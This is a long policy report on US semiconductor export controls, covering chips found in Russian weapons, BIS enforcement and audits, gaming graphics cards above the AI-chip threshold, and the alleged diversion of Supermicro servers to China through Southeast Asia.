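The Commerce Department struggled to visit 390 computers in 1998, and manufacturers now ship around a trillion semiconductors a year. Russian missiles and drones contain many of the same chip models used in cars and washing machines. By August 2026 Ukraine had counted 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. About 90 percent of the cruise missiles and drones used in Russian attacks contained Japanese-made electronics, according to Chuang's *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (2026). Most of the electronics were civilian parts shipped through third countries.

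The chips are also cheap. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, studied customs records of NuanQin Technology, a Shenzhen company that presents itself as a maker of smart adult toys. One batch of 10,000 integrated circuits that the company sent to a Russian importer cost $17,214, or about $1.72 a chip, according to the news report *РФ закупает чипы для ВПК через Китай, маскируя их под секс-игрушки*. The batch cost less than a single Nvidia H100. The company made at least 30 such shipments in two years, worth about $425,900 in total.

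### Why regulators switched to customs codes

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, BIS began requiring licenses for many goods that Russian buyers could previously import freely, and it refused nearly all applications. It also used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Most of the chips in Russian weapons were EAR99, the label for items that fall under BIS's rules but are not on the American control list. A technical threshold could not separate military chips from civilian ones, because a missile and a washing machine may contain the same controller.

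Investigators then found American-branded parts in the Iranian drones that Russia was using. In February 2023 BIS responded with a list of EAR99 goods, including semiconductors, identified by customs code. The first six digits of these codes are the same in nearly every country, so the United States and its allies could control the same goods without first agreeing on technical definitions. The codes also appear on shipping documents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Imposes Additional Export Restrictions in Response to Russia's Brutal War* (2023) explains that the government wanted to track and count these exports.

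Code 8542.31, for instance, covers processors and controllers. Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *New Export Control Measures on Iran Address Iranian UAVs* (2023) explains that the control applies to any good whose longer national code begins with the listed six digits. An exporter therefore can't avoid it by choosing a slightly slower model, as computer buyers could in the 1990s. But the code doesn't depend on performance, so a one-dollar controller and a very fast processor can share it.

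By June 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had added more than 500 further codes and controlled 22 entire chapters of the tariff schedule, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024). Most of the trade still allowed was in farm goods and medicine.

### The Common High Priority List

With so many goods under control, officials needed to tell exporters which ones mattered most. BIS, the European Union, Japan and Britain drew up the Common High Priority List, which grew from 38 codes in July 2023 to 50 in February 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) sorts them into these tiers:

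| Tier | Codes | Goods | Why they are in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Critical to guided weapons; Russia makes none of its own; few manufacturers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Wireless and navigation equipment, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers coalition goods |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, connectors, cameras | More suppliers worldwide |
| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, sights, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other weapon parts |
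| 4.A | 11 | Equipment to make and test electronics | Needed to produce components |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and parts | Needed for precision manufacturing |

The ranking reflects how badly Russia needs a good and how hard it is to replace, not how easily officials can police it. The 50 codes also cover some goods on the control list, including AI chips under entry 3A090.

### What distributors have to look for

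A distributor in Texas can usually ship an unlisted chip to a trader in Hong Kong without a license. The trader needs a license to send the chip on to Russia, but a dishonest trader won't apply for one. The customs-code rule therefore blocks direct sales to Russia, but stopping resale through a trader depends largely on whether the distributor notices something wrong with its customer.

*Exporting Commercial Goods*, joint guidance from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (the Export Enforcement Five), advises exporters to compare each customer's purchases with its record before the invasion. A company outside the coalition is suspicious if it bought nothing before February 24, 2022, if it had never bought tier 1 or 2 goods until then, or if its orders for them have risen sharply since. The guidance also advises exporters to check when a new customer was founded,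 whether its business fits the order and whether its address is a private home. Paying far above the market price is another red flag.

In October 2023 BIS recommended that exporters get a signed statement from customers outside the coalition before selling them goods in tiers 1 and 2, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023). A smuggler can sign a false statement, but the document makes it harder to claim later that he misunderstood the rules. In July 2024 BIS asked companies to check customers against the Trade Integrity Project, an online list of third-country suppliers that have sent high-priority goods to Russia since the invasion.

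The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns some companies privately. *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024) describes four types of notice. A "supplier list" letter names foreign companies that aren't on any public list but have supplied destinations of concern, and BIS expects the recipient to examine any order from them closely. An "is informed" letter imposes a license requirement, as the notice to the German seller of aluminum tubes did. By June 2024 BIS had told more than 130 American distributors about restrictions on known suppliers to Russia, but distributors in other countries sell the same chips.

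Smugglers can also change a company's name faster than officials can list it. In June 2024 BIS began putting addresses on the Entity List without naming a company, starting with eight in Hong Kong. Many shell companies had used them, often through firms that rent out temporary offices. Any company that uses a listed address now needs a license for goods on the control list and for unlisted goods that BIS controls by customs code, according to Gibson Dunn's *New BIS Export Controls Target Russian and Belarusian Industrial Sectors*. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added four more addresses that autumn.

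Two of the first eight address-only entries on the Entity List were Room 1318-19 and Room 1318-20 in the same building, so a smuggler may only need to rent a neighboring office to avoid a listing. Sellers also told BIS that they lacked the data to screen for addresses. Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024) reports that one company does not always ask for an address at the point of sale.

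Export checks on chips don't work if the chip reaches Russia inside another product. An investigation reported in BlackSeaNews' *Китайские компании помогают дронам РФ обходить ПВО и бомбить Украину* found a programmable chip from the American company AMD at the center of a Chinese modem that Russian drones carry. Chinese companies had bought such chips through intermediaries. To stop this, a distributor would have to know what a modem maker's customers do with the modems.

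### Fewer direct shipments, more through Hong Kong

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers rely mainly on what other countries report selling to it. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the Kyiv School of Economics, found that the value of these reported sales of high-priority goods had fallen by more than half. Direct exports from coalition countries had almost disappeared, and China's share had risen from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

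For two of the four chip codes, sales from Hong Kong rather than mainland China replaced the coalition's sales. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean Russia still gets mostly coalition-made chips by a longer route. They found little evidence of large-scale rerouting through Russia's customs union with Kazakhstan and other neighbors, except for some goods such as network equipment.

Three months later, KSE published a less favorable estimate in *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), which compares the official figures with records of individual import transactions. Hong Kong's reported exports of high-priority goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but the transaction records suggest that actual shipments roughly doubled. KSE puts the possible gap between official and estimated trade at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong, $6–7 billion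 for mainland China, and less than $1 billion for the coalition.

By these estimates, Russia's imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded their pre-war level before falling in 2024. Integrated circuits are the only tier in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded the pre-war level. Researchers obtain the transaction records unofficially, and the records may be incomplete, but they would have to overstate the trade substantially for the official account of chip imports to be correct.

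### What Russia pays

Higher prices are the best evidence that the controls hurt Russia. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300 percent for high-priority goods, or four times what China's other customers paid, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or ordered less at a time, and the premium grew as Russia came to depend on Chinese suppliers. But compared with world prices, the premium on everything Russia imported was below 50 percent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen in recent months.

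Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on method, and they do not claim that the controls caused the premium. A second study, described in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, found a similar effect for one product, Chinese ball bearings. Russia spent 76 percent more on them in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0). Turkish sellers raised their prices for sanctioned goods by 25 to 55 percent compared with other exports.

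Chinese sellers charged Russia the smallest premiums for tiers 1 and 2, which include the integrated circuits. A percentage premium also matters less on a cheap part. If a long-range drone contained a hundred chips at $1.72 each and their price quadrupled, the drone would cost about $500 more, on top of a price in the tens of thousands of dollars. Quadrupling the price of a machine tool can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to the cost of equipping a factory.

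### The Senate report of December 2024

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent 15 months examining why American chips kept appearing in Russian weapons. Its majority staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), blames both Congress and BIS. The agency's budget for its core work had stayed about flat since 2010 after inflation, while its yearly licensing workload had doubled since 2012 to more than 40,000 applications. Its main computer systems dated from 2006, and a search for a company ending in "Inc." could miss the same company filed under "Incorporated".

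BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. It counted 1,304 end-use checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal 2022 and 2023, but only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Four large American chip makers sent nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021. Some countries had no officer covering them, and BIS could send a visiting team there only every two or three years. A team completes 25 to 30 checks in a week, so one more trip could have increased the number of checks in Armenia several times over. The shortage of staff and travel money limited checks, at least in small transit countries.

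The staff also found that BIS had not used powers it already had. It had never brought a case based on the "high probability" part of the legal test for knowledge. It did not require chip companies' compliance programs to include any particular measures, and from fiscal 2022 to May 2024 it reviewed the programs of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS told the subcommittee that its requests for company records might discourage firms from cooperating voluntarily.

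The report recommends giving BIS more money, raising fines, charging companies that ignore red flags, making parts of compliance programs mandatory and requiring regular outside reviews. To support larger fines, it cites the German company Siemens, whose $800 million in American penalties for bribery in 2008 persuaded other firms to take the bribery law seriously. In the nearly two years after January 2025, Commerce fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

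### The inspector general's audit

On May 4, 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general published *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (OIG-26-019-A), which examines how BIS had checked for diversion to Russia and Belarus. The audit covers fiscal 2022 and 2023, like the Senate's figures, but counts only the 676 checks that BIS's case system recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus.

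Officers had rated 544 of the checks favorable, 38 unfavorable because they saw signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because they could not reach a conclusion, for instance when they could not find the company. The auditors reviewed all 132 unfavorable and unverified checks and chose 25 favorable ones, for a sample of 157. The audit is therefore strong evidence about how BIS handled unfavorable and unverified checks, but weak evidence about the favorable ones.

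Eight specialists in the United States chose which shipments the officers should check. Most did not know about BIS's targeting guidelines or did not use them. One searched transactions up to 12 months old, and another searched those up to five years old. None carried out a risk assessment. They looked through millions of shipping records by hand, often in spreadsheets, and kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack." Auditors had reported similar problems in 2020, and the guides that BIS wrote in response mainly explained how to enter data.

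Record-keeping was also poor. The case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157 checks. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report.

Follow-up matters especially for chips because an inspector who visits a distributor months after a sale will rarely find them, so the visit mainly tests whether the company is genuine. That result is useful only if BIS acts on it before the company's next order. BIS should have opened an investigative lead after each of the 38 unfavorable checks but did not for seven. After an unverified check, specialists are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list within days. They did so promptly in 26 of the 94 cases, took between two months and nearly two years in 53, and never did so in 15. They added 19 companies only after the auditors asked. One company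 had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

The audit makes six recommendations, and BIS replied to them on March 24, 2026, after seeing a draft.

| Recommendation | BIS's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Write rules for choosing shipments, keeping records, following up and supervising | Agreed |
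| 2. Train specialists and supervisors in the new rules | Agreed |
| 3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools | Disagreed: work on such tools had begun, subject to funding |
| 4. Choose shipments systematically, using red flags and trend reports | Agreed |
| 5. Make sure supervisors confirm follow-up before closing a check | Agreed |
| 6. Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS needs to check | Disagreed: an arbitrary number would encourage rushed checks |

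The auditors accepted the work on automated tools as meeting the third recommendation. They asked BIS to reconsider the sixth, since the agency already sets yearly targets for end-use checks and Congress had recently given it money to hire more officers.

BIS also objected to the audit's statement that it checks less than 1 percent of exported items, pointing out that most American exports are outside its authority or, like farm goods, pose little risk. The objection is fair, but BIS did not offer a better figure, such as the share of high-priority shipments to known transit countries that it checks. The assessment in the sixth recommendation could provide one.

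BIS also argued that its checks worked, because almost 20 percent (132 of 676) had non-favorable results. But more than two thirds of those results were unverified, and BIS had never put some of the companies involved on its watch list. The rate also does not show how much diversion the specialists missed, because they had picked shipments they considered risky.

### Cost and delay, or goods too common to control

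One reading of this record is that the controls raised Russia's costs and slowed its purchases without stopping them. Direct sales nearly ended and prices rose, which supports this reading. Russia's arms factories also needed far more parts in 2023 than in 2021, so imports at the pre-war level could still have left them short. But Russian carmakers and other civilian manufacturers cut production, which freed some chips for weapons.

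The other reading is that the controls failed because anyone can buy these chips. The increase in Russia's estimated chip imports and the small premium support this reading. So does TechRadar's August 2026 report that Russia was racing to build 11,000 strike drones in a month.

Comparing the tiers helps to show whether the problem was weak enforcement or goods that were too common to control. BIS had the same staff and computers for every tier, so its weaknesses alone do not explain why integrated circuits reached Russia more easily than bearings. Few companies make advanced chips, which is partly why they are in tier 1, but thousands of traders resell them, and a box of 10,000 is easy to ship. For this tier, the evidence favors the second explanation. For bearings and machine tools, the controls are better described as having raised costs.

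The number of goods isn't the whole explanation, however. Machine tools are heavy and relatively few, but they are the only tier in which Russia's imports rose in the official data. China made substitutes and was willing to sell them. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) argue in *China's Support for Russia* that Europe could press Beijing to stop, because Europe bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025 and has barely used that leverage. They recommend a policy without testing it, but they identify a political choice that more inspectors could not replace.

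The data are less useful for judging whether better enforcement would have worked. Estimated imports fell in 2024, when BIS was warning distributors and listing addresses, but the US government had also begun threatening foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Trade totals can't separate the effects of these measures. Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium after the threat to banks.

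Nobody publishes figures on how long export controls delay these chips. The nearest evidence is the manufacturing date on some of them. YAC News reported on November 26, 2026, that a Russian Geran-4 drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. The chips went from a factory to a drone over Ukraine in about eight months at most, including the time to build the drone.

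## Gaming graphics cards above the AI chip threshold

The fastest gaming graphics cards exceed a performance limit that BIS wrote with data centers in mind, whereas the chips in Russian weapons were too slow for such a limit to single out. In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that had gone on sale a year earlier for $1,599. Japan's trade ministry had run into a similar difficulty with the PlayStation 2 in 2000.

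### How the limit reached a gaming card

The first chip rule, in October 2022, required a license to sell a chip to China if it both reached 4,800 on the speed measure BIS then used and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The RTX 4090 met the speed condition, but it plugs into a standard desktop slot that carries about a tenth of that data rate, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license.

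Nvidia then made two data center chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which matched the AI speed of the restricted versions but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, which extended the controls to both chips and to the RTX 4090.

BIS replaced it with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that buyers could otherwise buy a larger number of smaller data center chips with the same combined computing power. A chip now falls into the stricter tier of entry 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a density of 5.92 reaches a TPP of 4,800 at about 811 square millimeters, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. Since 1,600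 is a third of 4,800, a designer can't escape the rule by splitting such a chip into three. A second tier covers somewhat weaker or less dense data center chips.

The density test would have covered much of Nvidia's gaming range if it had applied to every product. The RTX 4070, a mid-range card that cost $599, has a TPP of about 1,870 and a density of 6.3. BIS therefore excluded chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

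Marketing also affects the rules for chips with a TPP above 4,800. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 4090 and in the L40, a data center card with a TPP of about 5,800. An exporter needs a license to send an L40 to China, and until January 2026 BIS's default was to refuse. For the RTX 4090, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), under which the exporter notifies BIS of the sale and waits 25 days while the agencies decide whether to object. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described this as a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips".

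The procedure resembles the ten-day notices that Congress required for fast computers in 1997. The exporter needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS only before the first shipment under it. The exception cannot be used to supply a military user. For countries that are under American missile or security controls but not an arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia, the exception applies without notice. Sales within China need no notice either, so BIS may not learn when a card already there is resold.

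BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, including those for the weaker data center chips. That would add roughly 7 percent to a workload of more than 40,000 license applications, though BIS estimated that each notice would take an exporter only about 20 minutes.

### The arithmetic for four cards

The RTX 4090 performs 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, counting multiplications and additions separately, and its chip measures about 609 square millimeters:

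TPP = 330.3 × 16 = 5,285

Density = 5,285 ÷ 609 = 8.7

The same calculation for its successors and for the versions that Nvidia made for China gives these results under the 2023 rule:

| Card | TPP | Density | To China | To Saudi Arabia | To Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS first | Exception, no notice | No license |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | No license | No license | No license |
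| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Notice to BIS first | Exception, no notice | No license |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | No license | No license | No license |

Nvidia never announced using the exception to keep selling the RTX 4090 in China. It withdrew the card there and in late December 2023 launched the RTX 4090D, which has 11 percent fewer processing cores and the same official price of 12,999 yuan. Earlier that month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". BIS took no action against the RTX 4090D, even though nine of them match the peak speed of eight RTX 4090s.

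Nvidia released the RTX 5090D in January 2025 with the same number of cores as the ordinary RTX 5090, and limited only its AI performance, by about 29 percent. Games ran almost as fast as on the ordinary card. After the US government began restricting chips by memory bandwidth as well, Nvidia replaced the 5090D in China that August with a version that has less memory bandwidth and 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.

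### A market of tens of millions of cards

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics industry, counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped worldwide in 2024. Only a small share were above the threshold. In the game store Steam's hardware survey, about 1 percent of users had an RTX 4090 in late 2024. Steam had reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, so probably more than a million of the cards were in use. Together they would have had about the peak speed of 400,000 H100s, though most were in gamers' homes and offices.

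Nvidia supplies the chips for most of these cards to board makers such as Asus and MSI, which sell the finished cards through distributors to online stores, computer shops and companies that build PCs. Owners resell them on eBay and similar sites. In 2025 used RTX 4090s in the United States still sold for more than their original price, partly because AI developers wanted them too.

Chinese prices for the RTX 4090 jumped as soon as BIS announced the 2023 rule, and within days sellers were asking 20,000 yuan or more. The price of one card could therefore cover a plane ticket for someone carrying several in a suitcase.

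### Cards rebuilt for AI servers

Gaming cards are built for single-user desktop computers, but the *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that Chinese workshops had taken apart thousands of them and reused their main components in AI hardware. One factory manager said his business had processed more than 4,000 cards in December, over four times as many as in November. By early 2025, Chinese sellers were offering RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount, for roughly $3,000 to $4,000. In August 2025, the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus published a documentary in which traders and repairers in China discussed the business.

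Nobody has published a reliable total. At 4,000 cards a month, the factory in the *Financial Times* report would have processed the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s in a year. That is small compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but the factory had competitors. The monthly figure also covers the month after the rule took effect, when traders may have been using up stock, and some of the cards had probably entered China legally before then.

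Price helps explain why buyers choose gaming cards. An RTX 4090 at its launch price cost about 30 cents per unit of TPP, compared with about $1.58 for an H100 at $25,000. But the standard card has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and it lacks the fast links that let thousands of H100s work on one model. Developers who train large models need those links because the chips constantly exchange results.

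Running a trained model takes less hardware than training one. *PowerInfer* (2023), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported that a desktop computer with one RTX 4090 could run language models, including one with 175 billion parameters, at an average of about 13 tokens (word fragments) per second. A group at Tsinghua University later ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model at a similar speed on one RTX 4090 with a large amount of ordinary memory. These speeds suit one user or a small office. A company serving millions of people would need far more cards, and electricity and repairs would use up part of the saving.

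Laboratories also use gaming cards to adapt existing models and train small ones. No leading developer is known to have trained a frontier model mainly on them. DeepSeek, for example, reported training the model on which R1 is based on 2,048 H800s, which are data-center chips.

### When the buyer is a shopper

A Texas store that sells an RTX 5090 to a walk-in customer is making a domestic sale, so it needs no export license and has no reason to ask what the card is for. It doesn't collect an end-user statement or check the customer's name against the Entity List. Many stores limited buyers to one card each when the RTX 5090 was scarce, but they did so to stop resellers from buying up the stock.

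If the customer then takes the card to China, he becomes the exporter and the rule applies to him. BIS has no practical way to know, because its officers choose post-shipment checks from export records, and a card carried in a suitcase usually has none. A visit would also be pointless, because the new owner might have sold the card the same week. Nvidia's license terms for its gaming software forbid use in data centers, but they are a private contract that Nvidia can't easily enforce against someone who bought the card third-hand.

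Criminal export violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful, which is difficult and hardly worth the effort for a single card. A reseller who ships hundreds of cards leaves invoices, bank transfers and customs declarations that prosecutors can use as evidence.

In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a company called ALX Solutions in El Monte, California, with illegally exporting chips to China, allegedly including RTX 4090s and H100s. According to the complaint, the company made at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by businesses in Hong Kong and mainland China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024. Prosecutors relied on this mismatch between the declared buyers and the payers, which would not exist if a traveler paid cash for a single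 card. Cases that involve only gaming cards are hard to find.

### Changes since 2023

In April 2024 BIS split the exception in two, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) describes. NAC now covers exports that require a notice, and a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers those that don't.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised both exceptions and would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded it. Both exceptions predate the Diffusion Rule, so the rescission should return them to roughly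 their 2024 form.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Distributors that could previously ship an RTX 5090 to a shop in Singapore without a license must now obtain one or find an exception that applies. The 2023 exception may not cover these sales, because BIS wrote it for destinations in three country groups and none of the five countries belongs to them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports, but this does little for independent computer shops.

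Another part of the rule concerns data centers that supply computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million. About 2,270 RTX 4090s, 1,790 RTX 5090s or 758 H100s would reach it. RTX 4090Ds are outside entry 3A090, so a data center could install any number of them without bringing them under the new control.

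### Whether consumer cards are worth controlling

One argument for leaving gaming cards alone is that a stricter rule would gain little. A Chinese laboratory that can't get RTX 4090s can legally buy RTX 4090Ds, and needs only nine of them to replace eight RTX 4090s. Since a policy change in January 2026, BIS has also reviewed, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, which has more than twice the TPP of an RTX 5090. Checking millions of shoppers to withhold cards slower than the H200 would be a poor use of inspectors' time. The burden would fall mostly on gamers and on shops that have never dealt with export law.

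The argument that gaming cards are a leak in the export controls has become stronger as more computing power goes into running models. A cheap card with extra memory can substitute for a data center chip far better in running models than in training them. The consumer exclusion also depends on how the maker describes its product, and a workshop can convert a card marketed to gamers for use in servers. A license requirement cannot recover the more than a million RTX 4090s already in circulation.

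The volume of goods explains the difficulty of enforcement better than a shortage of staff does. Even with twice as many officers, BIS would have no address to visit and no purchase order to read. Controls on Nvidia and its large distributors are much easier to enforce, because a few companies can report or redesign a product before it reaches thousands of shops. These controls stopped official sales of the RTX 4090 in China and raised its price there. It makes sense to keep them and pursue bulk resellers, while accepting that some cards will get through.

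BIS has considered limiting what the product can do. In its 2023 rule, it asked for proposals for chips that work normally in small groups but can't join large clusters, and it might exempt such chips. This kind of limit could suit gaming cards, since few players need more than one. Nvidia tried something comparable in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, by selling the RTX 3060 with a limit on mining speed. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released software that disabled the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had published a way around such limits for nearly all the cards that had them.

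## Nvidia servers routed through Southeast Asia: end-use checks under strain

A gaming card can leave the United States in a suitcase without paperwork, but a server with eight of Nvidia's data center chips is far heavier and normally travels with an invoice and a shipping record. The server's maker can question the customer, and American officials can visit the customer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused three people of sending such servers to China on a large scale and leaving replicas in their place for inspectors to see.

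### One customer, $2.5 billion of servers

All three defendants had worked for or with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A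 logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion for only one period, although news reports often treat the whole sum as smuggled. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be about a fifth of Company-1's two-year purchases, diverted in about three weeks. The hurry may be explained by the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on May 15 and would have required licenses for most of Southeast Asia.

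The Justice Department did not say how many servers this was. A separate case against a California reseller gives a usable price, because he allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 restricted servers, or $281,000 each. At that price, and with eight chips in each server:

$510 million ÷ $281,000 ≈ 1,800 servers, or about 14,500 chips

$2.5 billion ÷ $281,000 ≈ 8,900 servers, or about 71,000 chips

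Some of Company-1's servers held Nvidia's newer and more expensive B200 chip, so the real numbers are probably lower. An FBI official referred to "hundreds of servers", which would be consistent with the $510 million only if the servers averaged more than half a million dollars each.

BIS probably had no chance to review these sales in advance. Until the rule of November 2026, an exporter could send advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand without a license, unless the buyer's ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. Company-1 presented itself as a local customer, so Supermicro was the first party responsible for questioning that claim.

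### Replicas in a warehouse

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the company had enough data center space for its servers.

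The compliance staff had asked a good question. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 8,900 of them would need roughly 90 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large data center. A lease is easy to forge if the landlord or the tenant cooperates, but a bill confirmed directly by the electricity company would have been much harder to fake. The checks on MKS pressure transducers had a similar weakness, because headquarters relied on what the Shanghai sales office told it about the customers.

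In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors visited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled such storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines, after the real ones had gone to China. The stored servers would have been suspicious even if they were genuine, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that really needed $2.5 billion worth of them would have little reason to leave thousands in boxes.

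The Commerce Department scheduled its own post-shipment verification for December 2025. Before the visit, according to prosecutors, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything to look as if it had come from Supermicro. Surveillance cameras filmed them. During the inspection, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer about the servers supposedly in storage, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

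An inspector who compares stickers with an invoice confirms only that the stickers match. That was a reasonable check for a fast computer in 1998, when the machine was usually running in an office and a convincing copy would have cost more than evading the inspection was worth. A boxed server now sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so a smuggler can easily afford to build a replica.

### Where the prosecutions stand

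The court unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). His lawyer had told the judge that documents the government was demanding from Supermicro could matter to the defense.

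Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did, which a jury still has to decide.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the defendants deceived it. The company has received subpoenas or inquiries from the US attorney, the Securities and Exchange Commission, BIS and foreign authorities, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026). In August the company said an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board. The same month, Taiwan indicted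 nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide server exports to China. They reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (Slashdot, 2026).

Some news reports have confused Sun, the Supermicro contractor, with Greg Lui, the California reseller who allegedly bought the 27 servers. Agents arrested Lui on October 1, a week before Sun's plea, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment charges him with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No conviction of Lui had been reported by early December 2026.

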